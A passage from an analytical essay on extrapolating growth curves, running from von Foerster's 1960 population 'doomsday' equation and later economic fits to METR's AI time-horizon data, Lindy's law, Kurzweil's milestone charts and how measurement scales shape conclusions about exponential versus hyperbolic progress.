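The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. That criticism is fair to the equation but less fair to the paper, in which von Foerster and his coauthors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to a little over two children. They mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one way to do this. Their forecast was also conditional. The world has since made roughly the cut in births they recommended, mostly without any such mechanism.

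Still, a conditional forecast is only as useful as the reasons for expecting its condition to hold. The equation made growth depend only on the number of people alive, not on how many children they wanted. A reader in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, noticed this omission at once. In a letter of November 1960, which MacEachern found, she wrote that if women could have only the children they wished for, overpopulation would soon take care of itself. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

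### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Michael Kremer linked this population history to technology in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His basic model has two steps.

Suppose each person has some small chance of inventing something useful, and that everyone can then use it. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to population:

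(dA/dt)/A = gN

Now suppose, as Thomas Malthus did, that land is fixed and that people respond to plenty by having more surviving children. Better technology then raises the population until income per head is back at subsistence. N ends up tied to a power of A, say A^m, and its growth rate is m times that of technology. Putting the steps together gives

dN/dt = mgN²

This has r = 2, almost exactly what von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had found by fitting.

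Kremer also had a test that did not depend on extending the curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off several populations from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By about 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and then Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The order matches this prediction, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

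Because Kremer proposed a mechanism and not only a curve, we can look for the step that broke. His second step fails once people have fewer children as they get richer. His fuller model allowed for this, and by 1993 he could see it happening. His first step may still hold. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that falling population growth cancelled the singularity by breaking the loop, and that AI could repair the loop by turning money into researchers instead of children. That might be so, but two millennia of population figures contain no information about how well such a loop would work.

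The figures also do not confirm Kremer's mechanism in particular. Bellina and colleagues get the same N² by assuming that population growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, since reproduction takes two. This seems much less plausible to me than an explanation based on ideas, because a couple in a city of ten million does not have a thousand times as many children as a couple in a town of ten thousand. The 1960 paper had already argued that competition in a large population would more than outweigh the greater ease of finding a mate. But explanations based on pairs, coalitions and ideas all lead to the same curve, so its good fit does not show which of them is right.

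### Later dates

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with population figures up to 1998, estimates of world output for the same two millennia, and stock market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but all of their series bend upwards.

Finding the date was harder, because when they fitted all the parameters at once, many different solutions matched the data almost equally well. So they fixed the date in advance and checked how well the rest of the curve fitted. For population, curves with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all matched the recent acceleration, though the later dates fitted recent data better and old data worse. When they left the date free, a simple power law reached infinity in 2078, with an exponent that corresponds to r of about 1.5. The same kind of fit gave 2068 for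 the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P index.

Their headline date is 2052, give or take 10 years. It comes from more elaborate curves that add oscillations which speed up as the critical date approaches. There may be good reasons for such oscillations, but they bring extra constants, and the authors acknowledge that these are bound to improve a fit. The ten-year margin is also narrower than the range of dates from their simpler curves.

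Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked about eighty years before their date. They argued that growth curves in real systems round off near a singularity, and that humanity had probably already entered the transition to a new regime. But the data would look the same if hyperbolic growth had ended around 1970 and nothing special were going to happen in 2052. The slowdown cannot count as evidence for the date until there is some prediction on which the two explanations differ.

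The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev extended the approach to economic output. Bellina and colleagues report that output in his data rises with the square of population. If population follows 1/(t₀ − t), output must then follow 1/(t₀ − t)², which has r = 1.5 and reaches infinity on the same date. When fitted on its own, though, the economic curve reached infinity in 2005, more than twenty years before the population curve. Bellina and colleagues note that this is close to the financial crisis of 2008 but call the match a coincidence. They are surely right, since the curve predicts infinite output rather than a recession.

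David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, addressed a weakness that all of these fits share. They treat history as a smooth path with measurement errors around it, which leaves out the way a plague or an invention changes the level from which later growth starts. Roodman put chance events inside the growth equation, so their effects carry forward and the model produces a range of possible histories. Fitted to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the model gave 2047 as the median date for output to become infinite.

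He did not expect infinite output. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, capable of both explosion and collapse. That claim is more careful than a predicted date, and a model with randomness is an improvement on a smooth curve. However, the shocks in his model are independent. It can represent a lasting change, such as smaller families, only as a long streak of bad luck, and it predicts that acceleration will resume afterward.

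### Charlemagne, Napoleon and the last data point

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot defended the stability of their doomsday date by arguing that earlier rulers could have predicted it using their equation and the population figures of the time. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 the margin was about 10 years.

Bellina and colleagues use the example to argue the opposite, that the predicted date depends heavily on the last observation. They say Charlemagne would have put the singularity 300 years into his future, around 1100, and Napoleon only 30 years into his, around 1840. This misreads the original figures, which are margins of error around 2027, so the original estimates converge on one date instead of moving later over time.

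Their broader point still holds, though, because the convergence is less impressive than it sounds. Charlemagne lived about 1,200 years before 2027, so a margin of 300 years is a quarter of that time. Elizabeth's margin was also about a quarter, and Napoleon's and von Foerster's were about a seventh. Most of the improvement came from being closer to the predicted date. All four margins also assume that the equation is right and only its constants are uncertain, so they leave out the structural uncertainty that made the forecast fail.

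We can see how the date behaves once the equation goes wrong. The previous section showed that the time left equals 1 divided by the growth rate times (r − 1). Keep r at 2.01 and put in the growth of each period:

- growth between 1960 and 1974 puts the infinity in about 2015;
- growth between 1974 and 1987 puts it in 2038;
- growth between 1987 and 1999 puts it in 2058;
- growth between 2010 and 2022 puts it in 2105.

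The midpoints of the first and last periods are half a century apart, but the predicted date of doomsday moved ninety years later between them. A forecaster who faithfully updated the prediction would have seen the singularity get further away throughout that time, without ever having to give up the equation.

Chance alone can also move the date. In *Population Dynamics with Nonlinear Delayed Carrying Capacity*, Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2014) found that even a little noise in their population models greatly changes when a finite-time singularity occurs.

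### Old guesses and growth phases

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) doubted that there was a long hyperbolic trend to extend. He argued that estimates of population and output in the distant past are largely guesswork, so a neat pattern in them is weak evidence.

The doomsday curve supports his point. It gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ, less than a third of Johansen and Sornette's figure of about 300 million. Dividing the growth rate in each period by the population in billions shows how much this difference matters, because the result should be the same throughout history if r is 2.

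| Period | Population (billions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 1600 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.04% | 0.10 |
| about 1600 to 1804 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.25% | 0.32 |
| 1804 to 1927 | 1 to 2 | 0.56% | 0.40 |
| 1927 to 1960 | 2 to 3 | 1.23% | 0.50 |
| 1960 to 1974 | 3 to 4 | 2.05% | 0.59 |
| 1974 to 1987 | 4 to 5 | 1.72% | 0.38 |
| 1987 to 1999 | 5 to 6 | 1.52% | 0.28 |
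| 2010 to 2022 | 7 to 8 | 1.11% | 0.15 |

With these figures, the last column rises almost sixfold before falling to a quarter of its peak. The equation is roughly right only from the early nineteenth century to the 1970s, which is less than two centuries rather than twenty. The excellent fit of 1960 depended on low estimates of the ancient world's population, which nobody had counted.

Garfinkel proposed instead that history consists of separate phases, each with its own fairly steady growth, divided by a few great changes such as farming and industry. Hanson's three growth modes are the best-known version of this view. A curve drawn through a handful of points from different phases will look hyperbolic even if growth within each phase is exponential. On this reading, growth does not follow an equation that reaches infinity in finite time, and the present phase could continue indefinitely.

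Defenders of the hyperbola can reasonably reply that growth in the table rose in every period from 1600 to 1974, starting well before most of the world had industrialized, rather than jumping once from one steady rate to another. If this was a long transition between phases, it lasted for most of the period with usable data and is hard to tell from continuous acceleration. A model with phases also needs more constants than the hyperbola's three, because each phase has its own growth rate and starting date. It doesn't explain why the jumps happen, whereas Kremer's loop gives a reason for growth to speed up.

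I doubt the existing data can settle this dispute. It depends on whether growth was accelerating between the spread of farming and about 1500, the period with the worst data.

Reading history as a series of growth phases removes the date of the singularity but leaves open the possibility of something just as abrupt, so losing the date matters less to a cautious reader than one might expect. In Hanson's model, the world economy's doubling time fell by a factor of about 246 at the first jump between phases and 144 at the second. Another jump of that size would leave the economy doubling every nine to sixteen days, though two jumps are weak evidence for a third.

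### What the good fit was worth

Population growth did accelerate. Even if the ancient figures are wrong by a wide margin, a population that once took some 1,600 years to double and later doubled in 47 years, between 1927 and 1974, was not growing at a constant rate. A forecaster in 1960 who assumed exponential growth at the average rate of the past two millennia would have done far worse over the next thirty years than von Foerster did.

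The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* in October 2026, called the failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances". The authors thought they had avoided that mistake by using two thousand years of data, and they pointed out that the forecast extended the record by only 4 per cent.

The extrapolation should be measured by growth rather than by its 4 per cent of the calendar. The curve doubles slightly fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, six more times between 1958 and the end of 2025, and then infinitely many times in the months that remain. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot were therefore extrapolating far beyond their data, to population sizes that humans had never reached.

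## Can data on AI progress show which curve is right?

Even with perfect measurements, it is hard to tell early on whether AI progress follows an exponential, a hyperbola or an S-curve. People who measure AI can at least give the same tests to each new system, whereas von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had to rely on guesses about the ancient world.

Take three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double every year. One is the exponential 2^t, with t in years. Another is a logistic S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000. The last is the hyperbola

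A = (1 − t/100)^(−69.3)

which becomes infinite in year 100 and has a returns exponent of about 1.014.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 35 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | 1,482 |
| 15 | 970 | 32,768 | about 78,000 |
| 20 | 999 | about 1 million | about 5 million |

After five years and a thirtyfold gain, the highest curve is only 13 per cent above the lowest. By year 10 the S-curve is clearly below the other two, but the hyperbola is still less than 1.5 times as high as the exponential.

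A real forecaster has a harder task, because they must also estimate the growth rate from the data. An exponential that grows 2.04-fold a year instead of twofold stays within 3 per cent of the hyperbola for the first five years. The S-curve's ceiling is just as hard to estimate, because raising it from a thousand to a million changes the curve's value in year 5 only from 31 to 32.

### How METR measures a time horizon

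Many recent arguments about the shape of AI progress use data from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task.

To measure it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks against the clock, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

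log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The chance is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the AI is usually several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

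The data on human times are weakest for the longest tasks, which now matter most. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of the 228 tasks lack usable measurements, so an expert's estimate is used instead. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more.

METR (2026) says its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. An error that large in year 10 of the table would hide the difference between the exponential and the hyperbola. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

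### Three doubling times

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives a doubling time. The doubling time depends on where the line starts. These are the figures METR published in January 2026, when it moved from an older set of 170 tasks to the current 228. The last column starts from the 320 minutes METR gave for Claude Opus 4.5 and doubles them five times, to about 170 hours, or a working month.

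| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 2.7 years |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.8 years |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.2 years |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so both figures in the top row use the old values for them.)

The doubling time shortens as the starting date moves later. Super-exponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single switch, around 2024, to a faster exponential, or a new technique on its own S-curve that had not yet slowed down. The trend line since 2024 is also based on fewer than eleven models.

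Some of the trend's steepness comes from how the horizons are measured. The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. This was the main reason the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although the AI models had not changed. In March 2026, METR also corrected a fitting mistake that made trends look steeper because it tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones (METR, 2026).

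The longer trends stayed much the same after these changes. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* uses a later version of METR's results, which includes models up to April 2026. It gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

### A hyperbola fits best, until the correction

In 2025, after METR had added GPT-5 to its chart, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong reported that a hyperbola fitted the time horizons better than an exponential. The curve had the same form as von Foerster's:

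H = C / (t₀ − t)^q

Here H is the horizon, and if it were infinite, AI could do METR's kind of task at any length. H would become infinite on 6 November 2025 with q = 1, in May 2026 with q = 2, and on 15 November 2026 with q = 3, two days after von Foerster's doomsday. The contributor thought q should not be above 3.

Another contributor then read the code and found that it fitted the two curves differently. It fitted the hyperbola by minimising the squared errors in the raw horizons, and the exponential by minimising the squared errors in their logarithms. The post had compared both curves by their errors in the raw horizons, which gave the hyperbola an unfair advantage.

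When the critic fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the ranking reversed. The exponential had a total error of 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2 (0.209 in a longer write-up by the same critic). The exponential also had the lower error when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The original author accepted the correction.

The method of fitting matters this much because using raw errors gives the newest models nearly all the weight. On METR's old tasks, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. A 10 per cent error is about half a minute for the first model and 17 minutes for the second. When the errors are squared, the second counts about a thousand times as much. Fitting to logarithms counts both equally, which is better suited to measurements whose uncertainty is also proportional.

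The original post's fit gave another reason for doubt, because it kept improving as q rose, all the way to 40. A hyperbola with a high q and a distant t₀ is almost an exponential, like the one in the first table, so the fit improved as the curve became less hyperbolic.

The dates for q = 1, 2 and 3 have passed, and those three curves have failed. But the same post gave May 2027 for q = 4 and December 2027 for q = 5, so anyone who wants to keep the hyperbola can raise q.

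### The S-curve from Wharton

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used METR's data to argue for the opposite conclusion. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic S-curve to the raw horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's midpoint, after which growth in minutes per year slows, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

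A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here falls in June. Of the 15 models, the closest in date before and after the midpoint were o3, released that April with a published horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July with a horizon of 109 minutes. A curve passing between those two values in June would level off at twice that height, between 3.1 and 3.6 hours.

The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison has the same mismatch as the one on LessWrong, because METR had fitted its curve to logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it. They say that levelling off and continued exponential growth are both plausible.

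The second model multiplies two S-curves. One represents the basic ability of language models, and the other represents "reasoning", the newer practice of training models to work through a problem in steps before answering. The curves' midpoints are in November 2024 and June 2026. The model stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levels off.

New measurements soon cast doubt on the simple S-curve. In December 2025, METR had already published a time horizon of 289 minutes (4.8 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5, though the confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to 21. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR added an estimate of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview.

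The comparison is somewhat biased against the S-curve, because the later estimates come from METR's new tasks. METR did not retest Grok 4 on these, but o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has one of 214 minutes. That would put the ceiling between about 4 and 7 hours. The twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is still well above this, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers about sixteen months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Opus 4.6 alone was therefore weaker evidence against the S-curve than it looked on a chart, though Mythos strengthened the case.

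In January, Cotra, who works at METR, extended the exponential, allowing for some acceleration, and predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this prediction was much too low.

Testing the two-part model requires evidence from after July 2026, but by then METR's tasks were too short for the best models. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November it published new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new tests include much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models do worse on work that takes judgement. The continued growth is evidence against a levelling-off in mid-2026, but weaker evidence than a result on the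 original tasks would have been.

The idea behind the two-part model is harder to refute. Ge and colleagues show mathematically that several S-curves multiplied together can keep growth going until the last one passes its midpoint, so if progress continues, one can add another S-curve for the next breakthrough. They accept that their forecast depends on whether such a breakthrough comes, and that people who know the technology would have to judge that.

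An S-curve with a high enough ceiling fits almost any data that an exponential fits. METR has seen no slowdown in the growth of time horizons, but that is not enough reason to reject the S-curve as a poor fit, as it does. METR's better objection is that small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. In the opening example, curves with ceilings of a thousand and a million differed by 3 per cent in year 5.

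### Four curves through the same points

One way to avoid such mismatches is to fit every shape by the same method. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did this with a statistical model from educational testing that estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together. He tried four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon; a quadratic, which corresponds to super-exponential growth; a power law, which can give either; and a curve that levels off.

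All four fitted about equally well. Their forecasts did not agree, as the average dates show. (The 125-year threshold comes from a group of forecasters who use it in their model of when AI could take over coding.)

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
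| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. His method starts with a range of dates that seem plausible beforehand and uses the data to narrow it. The range hardly changed because METR's results contained practically no information about the date, so any date taken from this fit would mostly reflect the range assumed at the start.

In the power-law version, Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential. His main analysis covers only the newer task set, and a commenter familiar with METR's work suggested that the full record since 2019 would favour an exponential or something slightly faster. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes still scored about equally, and none fitted the change of pace around 2024 well.

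More data will help only if task length tracks difficulty for AI consistently across the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute the exponential trend so far, but warn that difficulty may also level off or rise sharply among longer tasks. If it levels off, the horizon could shoot up without much gain in ability, and a sharp rise in difficulty could look like a ceiling on progress.

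### Signs of a faster pace

In November 2026 METR published evidence from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

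In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump with the pace otherwise unchanged, though he notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for one. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

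On a hyperbola, the growth rate doubles when half the time left before the curve reaches infinity has passed. The middle of the earlier period was about 22 months before October 2026, so if the growth rate did double, as estimated, the curve would reach infinity 22 months after October 2026, in August 2028. The same calculation gives late 2032 if the pace rose only 1.3 times, and September 2027 if it tripled. If progress instead moved to a faster exponential, the curve never reaches infinity. METR also allows that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

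Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real research tasks inside OpenAI, the horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart had suggested. However, four months is a short period in which to identify either a slowdown or an acceleration.

### A ceiling does not give a date

Critics of long extrapolations often say that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, agrees but argues that this does not tell us when the curve will bend. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would soon flatten out, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters kept predicting that solar growth would level off, but it continued. He adds the Wharton paper to these examples.

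The argument is sound, but Alexander chose his examples to show only one kind of error. The doomsday equation failed in the opposite way, by continuing a trend that was about to end. His example of air speed records shows that both errors are possible. New kinds of engine kept the record rising after each older kind had reached its limit, until it stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

Alexander suggests that people who know nothing about the causes of a trend use "Lindy's Law", the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. He dates the AI trend from 2019, so by this rule it would typically last another seven years, with a 22 per cent chance of ending within two.

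The arithmetic assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within the next x years is then

x / (a + x)

With a = 7 and x = 2, this is 2/9, or 22 per cent. The median is seven years, because the chance of ending within seven years is 7/14, or 50 per cent.

The result depends heavily on when one takes the trend to have begun. Alexander says to count from the last time it changed, which appears from METR's figures to have been around 2024. Counting from the start of that year, the trend was about two years old when he wrote, which gives a 50 per cent chance of another change within the next two years. Someone who regards AI as part of sixty years of progress in computing would get 3 per cent for the same period.

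The 1960 population forecast is a useful test of the rule. Its curve was thought to have held for nearly two thousand years, so the rule gave about a 1 per cent chance that the trend would end within twenty years, yet population growth peaked within about ten. If we count only from 1804, when the equation became roughly right, the chance rises to 11 per cent. One failure cannot refute a rule about probabilities, but a demographer who asked how much further death rates could fall had better grounds for a forecast. Alexander would agree, since he recommends the rule only when nobody understands the process.

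The rule also does not predict whether growth will level off or speed up when a trend ends, so 22 per cent is not the chance of a plateau.

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI will never reach some worrying level, and asks what their model is. Anyone who predicts a plateau for next year should answer that question, and so should anyone who predicts a take-off on a particular date, because METR's data can't show which prediction is right. Moss's four curves fit those data equally well, and one of them levels off. To choose between the curves, a forecaster needs evidence about causes, such as how much AI speeds up AI research and which resources might run out.

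## Does the answer depend on what is measured?

METR's record of AI time horizons goes back to 2019, while Ray Kurzweil's best-known charts go back about ten billion years, to the formation of the Milky Way. His charts show increasingly short intervals between milestones such as the first multicellular life, stone tools, farming, writing and the internet.

### Ten billion years on one chart

Each point on such a chart is a milestone. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten.

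Bellina and colleagues fitted the 27 milestones of the Modis-Kurzweil list, named after Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis. The gap between the Milky Way and life on Earth is six billion years, between farming and the wheel and writing about 6,100 years, and between nuclear energy and the internet 45 years. On the chart, the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

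The way the events are plotted accounts for much of the line's resemblance to a law of nature. If an event happened 1,000 years ago and the next one on the list has also happened, the wait between them was at most 1,000 years, so no point can lie above the diagonal. Few points will lie far below it either, because anyone covering ten billion years in 27 entries has to spread them out, with each event perhaps half as long ago as the one before. In this list, every wait is between 34 and 90 per cent of the time since the event that began it. Those percentages vary by less than a factor of three, on a chart that covers more than eight powers of ten.

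The line also puts the singularity near the year the chart is made, whatever that year is. If each wait is a fixed share of the time between the event and the year of the chart, the waits shrink to zero in that year. A scholar in 1500 who spaced a list of events the same way would have found a singularity in about 1500.

Compilers of milestone lists also know the recent past in more detail. The list has five milestones in the last 540 years and none in the two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells. Some of that difference is surely real, since growth in population and output did speed up, but the chart cannot show how much.

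### What 2029 and 2045 rest on

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level in 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. He bases both dates mainly on the falling price of computing, not on the milestones. He expects the price to keep falling because new kinds of hardware will replace those that can no longer be improved.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil estimated that a machine needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do the work of a human brain, and that $1,000 would buy this by around 2020. He allowed most of another decade for researchers to learn from the brain how to write the software. Extending the price trend to the mid-2040s, he calculated that $1,000 would then buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and that a year's spending of $1 trillion would create a billion times as much intelligence as that of everyone alive in 2005 combined.

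The predicted date depends on Kurzweil's choice of a billion as the threshold. By his numbers, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every nine months, so a threshold of a million would bring the singularity forward by seven or eight years. Kurzweil also measures intelligence in calculations per second, so a large computer with poor software would count as highly intelligent.

### The same milestones, the opposite forecast

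Modis used milestones like these to argue that the acceleration is nearly over. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the wait until the next one, and he assumed that all the milestones were equally important. The shorter the wait after a milestone, then, the more complexity it must have added. On this measure, the additions grew enormously over time. An exponential and an S-curve both describe that growth well, but Modis preferred the S-curve. Its midpoint falls near the end of the twentieth century, so the additions should start to shrink and the waits to lengthen.

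Future milestones could in principle decide between the two men, but the lists have no rules for what counts as a milestone. One forecaster could count ChatGPT as a new milestone while another treated it as part of the internet.

To answer the charge that he had picked convenient events, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists together, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists follow much the same line. This is a good answer to the charge, but it does not rule out a bias that all the compilers share. They all know recent history best, so their lists will all be weighted towards the present.

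The close agreement between dates fitted to different lists owes a lot to the method of fitting. Earlier authors, whose formulas Bellina and colleagues quote, calculated that the rate of milestones would become infinite in 2029 on the Modis-Kurzweil list, and in 2027 on a list of 20 milestones by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. When Bellina and colleagues refitted the two lists, which had hardly changed, the Modis-Kurzweil list gave their date of 2058 and Panov's gave 2016, give or take three years.

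Their date of 2058 depends heavily on the final wait, the 45 years from nuclear energy to the internet, because they draw a line through the waits and then pin it to that one. With the same slope, pinning the line to the previous wait puts the singularity in about 2018, and pinning it to the wait before that puts it in 2039. Dating the internet ten years earlier would make the 2058 date about twenty years earlier. They call a reliable estimate "almost impossible".

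The list also seems to contain a dating error. It puts the discovery of DNA's structure and the invention of the transistor in 1970, though both happened within a few years of 1950, and the sequencing of the human genome in 2015, more than a decade late. The ages make sense if they are counted back from 2000 instead of 2020, which would move the predicted singularity from 2058 to 2038 without changing the history or the mathematics.

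Even if we accept the fit, we might not notice this singularity by counting milestones, because the hyperbola describes their rate, and the count rises far more slowly. On the 2058 fit, fewer than 70 milestones would have occurred in all of history by one second before the rate becomes infinite.

Patent counts avoid the problem of hindsight because clerks record patents at the time. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of American patents grew very fast until about 1860 and roughly exponentially after that, with no finite-time singularity. The number of distinct codes the patent office uses to classify technologies grew linearly until 1980. But patent counts also reflect changes in the law and in what companies think is worth protecting. A forecaster can still choose a count that shows technology growing hyperbolically, exponentially or linearly.

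### Is chess progress linear or exponential?

A better list would not solve the corresponding problem for AI, because researchers have not agreed on what to count. One of the two difficulties Ord identifies is that they disagree about what intelligence is. Many treat it as the ability to do a wide range of tasks, but the AI researcher François Chollet defines it as the efficiency with which a system learns new ones. By his definition, a system that needs a thousand times more data to reach the same result is less intelligent.

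The other difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition of intelligence and could rank every AI system by it. The ranking would not show how far apart the systems are, and we cannot calculate a rate of progress without those distances.

Ability is easiest to put on a scale in chess, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The usual measure is the Elo rating, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 per cent of the available game points. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, plotted the ratings of chess programs over more than 30 years and found an almost straight line. The computer scientist Ed Felten took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear progress.

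An Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of a player's strength, where the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. A gain of 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8. At 50 points a year, roughly the historical rate for chess programs, a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent double every 2.4 years. The same progress is therefore linear when measured in Elo points and exponential when measured in odds.

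In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted the arithmetic but argued that Elo is the natural scale for skill. Chess officials chose it long before anyone argued about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. These facts show that the scale is convenient for organising tournaments, but they don't seem to settle how fast machines are improving. Ord regards the odds as the more fundamental quantity.

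Felten's other argument does not depend on the scale. Nobody can play better than perfectly, so ratings must level off. He estimated that a program that makes the best move 99 times in 100 would score at least 25% against a perfect player, which would put its rating no more than 200 points lower. He cited research that put perfect play at about 3,600 points and the best programs of 2018 at 3,400 to 3,500. Those figures could be wrong, but any limit on Elo ratings also limits the odds of winning.

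### What survives a change of scale

The standard equation of these models, dA/dt = kA^r, shows which conclusions depend on the scale. Suppose one researcher measures capability as A, and another prefers B = A^p, for some positive p. The systems and their ranking are the same. But B obeys

dB/dt = pkB^s, where s = 1 + (r − 1)/p

If r is 2 on the first scale, it becomes 1.5 when a researcher uses the square of A and 3 when they use the square root. An estimate of the returns exponent therefore means little without its scale, and two estimates are comparable only if they use the same one.

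The predicted date is the same whether A or B is measured. Moving from A to B multiplies the growth rate by p and divides (r − 1) by p, so their product, which determines the time left, does not change. An exponent above 1 for A is also above 1 for B.

Taking the logarithm of A changes more. It turns exponential growth into linear growth, and it turns e^(0.05t²), which grows faster than any exponential, into 0.05t², which grows more slowly than exponential growth. Whether progress is exponential or super-exponential therefore depends partly on how it is measured. A finite-time singularity remains, on the same date, because the logarithm of a quantity goes to infinity when the quantity does.

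Ord states the general rule that two measures agree on whether there is a singularity if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. Many measures fail this test, including some that engineers use every day.

Suppose a system gets 90 per cent of its tasks right and gains one percentage point a year. After ten years it gets everything right. Now measure the same system by the average number of tasks per failure:

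| Year | Tasks right | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

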